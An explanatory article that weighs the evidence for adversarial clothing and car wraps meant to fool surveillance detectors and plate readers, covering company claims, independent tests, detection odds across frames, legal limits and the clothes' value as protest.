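Rachele Didero began developing Cap_able's designs in 2019 as a student at the Fashion Institute of Technology in New York. An engineer friend there had been working on adversarial patches. The resulting sweaters, hoodies, T-shirts and trousers have patterns that should make software detect "zebras, elephants, giraffes or dogs", Didero says in The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*.

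A detector that finds a giraffe in the knitwear may still find the person wearing it. The wearer goes undetected only if the "person" box scores below the threshold or is discarded in favor of a higher-scoring "giraffe" box in the same place. All four animals are categories in the COCO dataset, so the knitwear, like the KU Leuven patch that looked like a teddy bear, may work less well on a security camera whose detector lacks such categories.

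Didero puts the success rate against YOLO at around 60 per cent. The company ran this test itself, and The Record gives no distances, number of frames or results for ordinary jumpers. The Record describes success as the software identifying a giraffe instead of a human face, but YOLO models trained on COCO detect whole people and have no category for faces.

This confusion matters because Cap_able has promoted the clothes as protection against face recognition. In 2023 NtechLab, a company that makes face recognition software, ran its program on Cap_able's demonstration video and reported that the program had found every face. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* describes two NtechLab videos that show both face detection and face recognition working on people in the clothes.

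NtechLab has an obvious interest in this result and chose what to publish. But the result is easy to believe, because the knitwear leaves the face bare and the pattern was never tested on software that looks only for faces. The company's spokesman also said that face recognition algorithms differ, so clothes are unlikely to work against several at once.

These clothes appeal partly because they leave the face bare. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* notes that authorities tend to treat a covered face as suspicious, and asks whether clothing alone could fool the cameras. Such clothes would also avoid breaking laws against covering the face at protests. However, they leave the face exposed to face recognition.

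### A home camera in Paris

The most useful independent test of such clothing was done for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. A journalist in Paris set up an ordinary Imou home security camera to alert her whenever it detected a human, then walked past it in ordinary clothes and then in each product. The camera did not detect her in any of the four products from the brand Yelo Pomelo or in any garment from AntiAI Clothing.

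The makers had no control over this camera or its software, which makes the test more informative than a demonstration on YOLO. But it is a small test, and the review doesn't give the distances, lighting conditions or number of walks. Many home cameras also wait after one alert before sending another, so the shirt could seem to work if the tester walked past in it too soon after walking past without it. Walking past in an ordinary loud shirt at the same intervals would have ruled this out.

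The reviewer tested Cap_able among other brands but reported no separate result for it. They say only that the company uses YOLO for its own tests and that its most expensive garment costs $770.

The clothes failed against a program that estimates the pose of a body, which the reviewer had trained with Google's Teachable Machine. It still worked when she wore garments that had hidden her from the Imou camera. The clothes may also fail against software that analyses behaviour, since it could recognise a fight or a fall from the positions of the limbs. It is not publicly known whether the Berlin system works this way.

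### Swearingen's patterns for clothes and cars

According to the security blogger Cluley, Swearingen started his project, noRecognition, because he wanted to attend a protest and was uncomfortable about being tracked. His claim is the broadest of the three. Cybercrime Magazine (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes patterns that prevent some of the most widely used surveillance cameras and licence plate readers from detecting the people or vehicles the patterns cover.

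Most of the evidence comes from digital tests. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* reports that Swearingen ran 31.7 million tests against 11 models and found patterns that beat each model separately, but he is still looking for one that beats many at once. A shirt worn around a city needs such a pattern because its wearer passes cameras from several manufacturers.

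hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand blog post about the project's research, gives the best account of the 11 models. It lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition networks. It reports that one of the person detectors came from the firmware of commercial cameras already in use. Testing on that model avoids much of the uncertainty about whether results transfer to real cameras.

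In simulation, clothing fully covered in a pattern hid people from the camera's model in 148 of 240 images, or 61.7 per cent. The project also measures how often the detector misses people in solid black clothing of the same size and subtracts that rate from the pattern's, which is a better control than many academic papers use. However, the blog post doesn't give the rate for black clothing in this test, so it is unknown how much better the pattern did. The simulation also leaves out the effect of printing, which weakened other patterns considerably.

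Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, reports that the 11 models are open-source and that success against companies such as Flock, Axon and Clearview is inferred from them. Success against one model taken from a camera would strengthen that inference for cameras with the same firmware, but would provide little evidence about other cameras.

### The drive past a Flock camera

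Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that read number plates. According to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, the software also records each vehicle's make, model, colour and type, and distinguishing marks such as damage. Flock reports that more than 5,000 American communities use its products. If the software doesn't detect a vehicle, it creates no record for police to search later, although the camera still takes the picture.

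On 7 August 2026, at the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas, Swearingen presented a test on one of these cameras. He and the car channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and driven it past the camera. According to TechSpot, he told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." Donut Media planned to release a video.

Of the three projects' tests, only this one used the kind of camera that police use. But Centrum.cz points out that it was one test on one camera, and that Swearingen had published no logs, complete video or independent check of the result. If the car made only one pass, the result rules out very little, as with the Marines' single attempt in the cardboard box.

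The camera might also have missed the car without the pattern. Tsui cites a report from the city of Roseville that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29 per cent of the time. That figure can't serve as the control, because misreading a plate is a different error from missing a whole car, but it shows why a control is needed. A convincing test would involve driving the same Yaris past the same camera many times, with the pattern, with a plain wrap and with its own paint, and publishing what the camera recorded on every pass.

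The digital tests are little help in judging the car wraps, because the reported success rates are for people. The 11 models listed in the blog post detect or recognise people and faces, although some can usually find cars too.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train their software on them. That is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the patterns. Some customers can pay for a pattern that nobody else has, which makes retraining harder. But a unique pattern on a car would also be the kind of distinguishing mark that Flock's software records, if it detects the car.

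The car was only a demonstration, and the products on sale are mainly T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters. Swearingen asked for $5,000 on Kickstarter and had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

### From a single frame to a whole walk

A high success rate per frame can still leave a wearer with poor odds. The outfit that Zhang and colleagues tested against nine defences hid its wearers from the undefended detector in about 96 per cent of frames. If frames are independent, the chance of avoiding detection in all of 30 frames is

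0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29

or 29 per cent. At 25 frames a second, 30 frames last 1.2 seconds. Someone who takes ten seconds to cross the picture appears in 250 frames, and their chance of avoiding detection in every one is about 1 in 27,000. At the 60 per cent that Didero gives for her knitwear, the chance of getting through just ten frames is 0.6 per cent.

Frames are not independent, however, because misses and detections tend to come in runs. Suppose that in every 250 frames the detector finds the wearer in one run of 10 and misses them in the other 240. The success rate is still 96 per cent. But a stretch of 30 frames overlaps the run of detections from only 39 of the 250 possible starting points, so the chance of avoiding detection for all 30 frames rises to 84 per cent.

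The chance of avoiding an alarm also depends on the rule that triggers it. The table shows this chance over 30 frames under two rules.

| What raises an alarm | Independent frames | Detections in runs of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 29% | 84% |
| Three detections in a row | 99.8% | 86% |

Requiring three detections in a row makes an alarm very unlikely if the detections are scattered at random. But if they come in runs, the requirement makes almost no difference, because a run that overlaps the 30 frames usually covers at least three of them. To work out the chance of an alarm, the wearer would therefore need to know how long the runs last and which rule the operator uses, as well as the success rate.

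Some systems also check fewer frames to save computing power. At five frames a second, the detector has six chances in 1.2 seconds. A wearer who evades detection in 96 per cent of frames would avoid all six 78 per cent of the time, even if the frames are independent.

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025) describes patterns optimised to keep the detector's confidence low throughout a walking sequence, and reports that printed garments worked reliably in indoor and outdoor recordings. Weckert lists this paper among the research behind his shirt, but he trained the pattern with the older AdvTexture code, so his shirt may not be as reliable over a whole walk.

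### Conditions that buyers can't control

Even the 96 per cent is probably too optimistic for a bought garment worn on the street. Zhang and colleagues knew which detector they were attacking and filmed from close by. A customer usually doesn't know which detector is in use or what its threshold is. The operator can also replace the detector with a software update, and the shirt's owner has no way of noticing.

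Auto.cz's *Jde zmást dopravní kamery legálně?* correctly observes that humans can't search every camera's recordings for people the software didn't mark, which is the main reason the patterns could be useful. But the operator can run a newer detector on stored video, so a shirt that works on the day of a protest may fail when police search the footage a year later.

Distance and lighting also change from one camera to the next. AdvTexture lost most of its effect on YOLOv2 between 2 and 7 metres, and street cameras often film people from farther away than that. Dusk or coloured street lighting can shift the pattern's optimised colours. A wearer with an 84 per cent chance of getting past each of five cameras would get past all five only 42 per cent of the time, if the results are independent.

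Researchers have criticised thin physical tests for years. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) found that papers which called their attacks "real world" included little physical testing, gave few details about participants, and often treated the test as an afterthought. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues tested face recognition disguises in real life for *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (2026), and concluded that digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of a live system.

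The notes to Swearingen's podcast interview acknowledge that person detection and face recognition are different problems. A shirt that removes the "person" box might still prevent face recognition if the software looks for faces only inside that box.

Another difficulty is that these patterns attract people's attention. Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* calls Weckert's pattern "loud" and notes that its wearer is very easy to spot. That would help a police officer looking for someone in a crowd. Long and colleagues say they designed their heat-activated T-shirt because such patterns are conspicuous.

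### Number plates and the law

Cluley notes that drivers who want to avoid plate readers can't legally obscure their plates, which is why Swearingen's patterns cover only the bodywork. Older tricks, such as reflective stickers that make a plate unreadable to a camera but not to a person, are also illegal, according to Auto.cz. So far, covering the bodywork with a pattern is legal.

Other rules may still apply to the wrap. According to Centrum.cz, a car's owner in the Czech Republic must register a change of colour within ten days. The plate must stay uncovered and fully legible, and window film must let through at least 75 per cent of light at the front and 70 per cent at the front sides. Police can bar a driver who breaks these rules from continuing the journey.

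Keeping the plate visible may defeat the purpose of the wrap. Some plate readers first detect the vehicle and then look for a plate within the detected area. If the pattern prevents the vehicle from being detected, these readers miss the plate too. Others search the whole image for plates, so the pattern on the doors does not affect them. The accounts of the Yaris test focus on the failure to detect the vehicle and do not make clear whether the camera could still read the plate.

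The law could change if the patterns turn out to work. Cluley leaves open whether wrapping a car to fool surveillance software might become an offence, and Auto.cz expects that authorities may want to ban the wraps because they could help criminals. A ban would be hard to write, since it would have to distinguish an adversarial pattern from an advertisement or an unusual paint job. A law could instead depend on the driver's intent, but that is difficult to prove when the wrap is also sold as a political statement.

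Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, expects that effective adversarial clothing would quickly become political and might be banned, according to The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*.

### Protest, and the objection that nobody has tested the clothes

Weckert presents his shirt mainly as a visible sign, worn in public, that not everyone consents to being analysed by machines. He writes that it is "not a tool for evading the police", and he promises no anonymity. Didero made a similar point about consent when she told the Mozilla Foundation that people can refuse cookies on a website but can't opt out of cameras in the street.

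Being conspicuous is an advantage when clothing is worn as a protest. Nicole Scheller, who co-founded the brand Urban Privacy, told Euronews that such clothes raise awareness because they are so eye-catching. A protest shirt can start a conversation even if cameras still detect its wearer.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that the clothes are "mostly security theater", meaning they make people feel safer without protecting them. He argues that there is no reason to trust them without serious testing, and that even a tested design may fail against the next version of the software. He quotes a commentator named Bell, who agrees that the products are not "tried and tested" but values them as a visible form of resistance.

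These views are compatible, since a garment can be a good protest even if it protects its wearer poorly. The danger is that a buyer who needs to stay anonymous might go to a demonstration with a bare face, trusting a jumper that has no effect on face recognition.

Weckert's disclaimers answer much of this criticism, but part of his political argument still depends on the shirt working. He asks how much trust people should place in systems that "can be undone by a piece of fabric". His tests show this only for YOLO, and he accepts that outsiders can't know how the Berlin system would react. His complaint that the public can't test that system is stronger, because it would hold even if the shirt failed.

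Schneier's criticism applies more directly to Cap_able, which has promoted its knitwear as protection against face recognition, and to Swearingen, who told TechCrunch that his patterns let people "opt out of being tracked". One drive past one camera is not enough evidence for that promise of protection.
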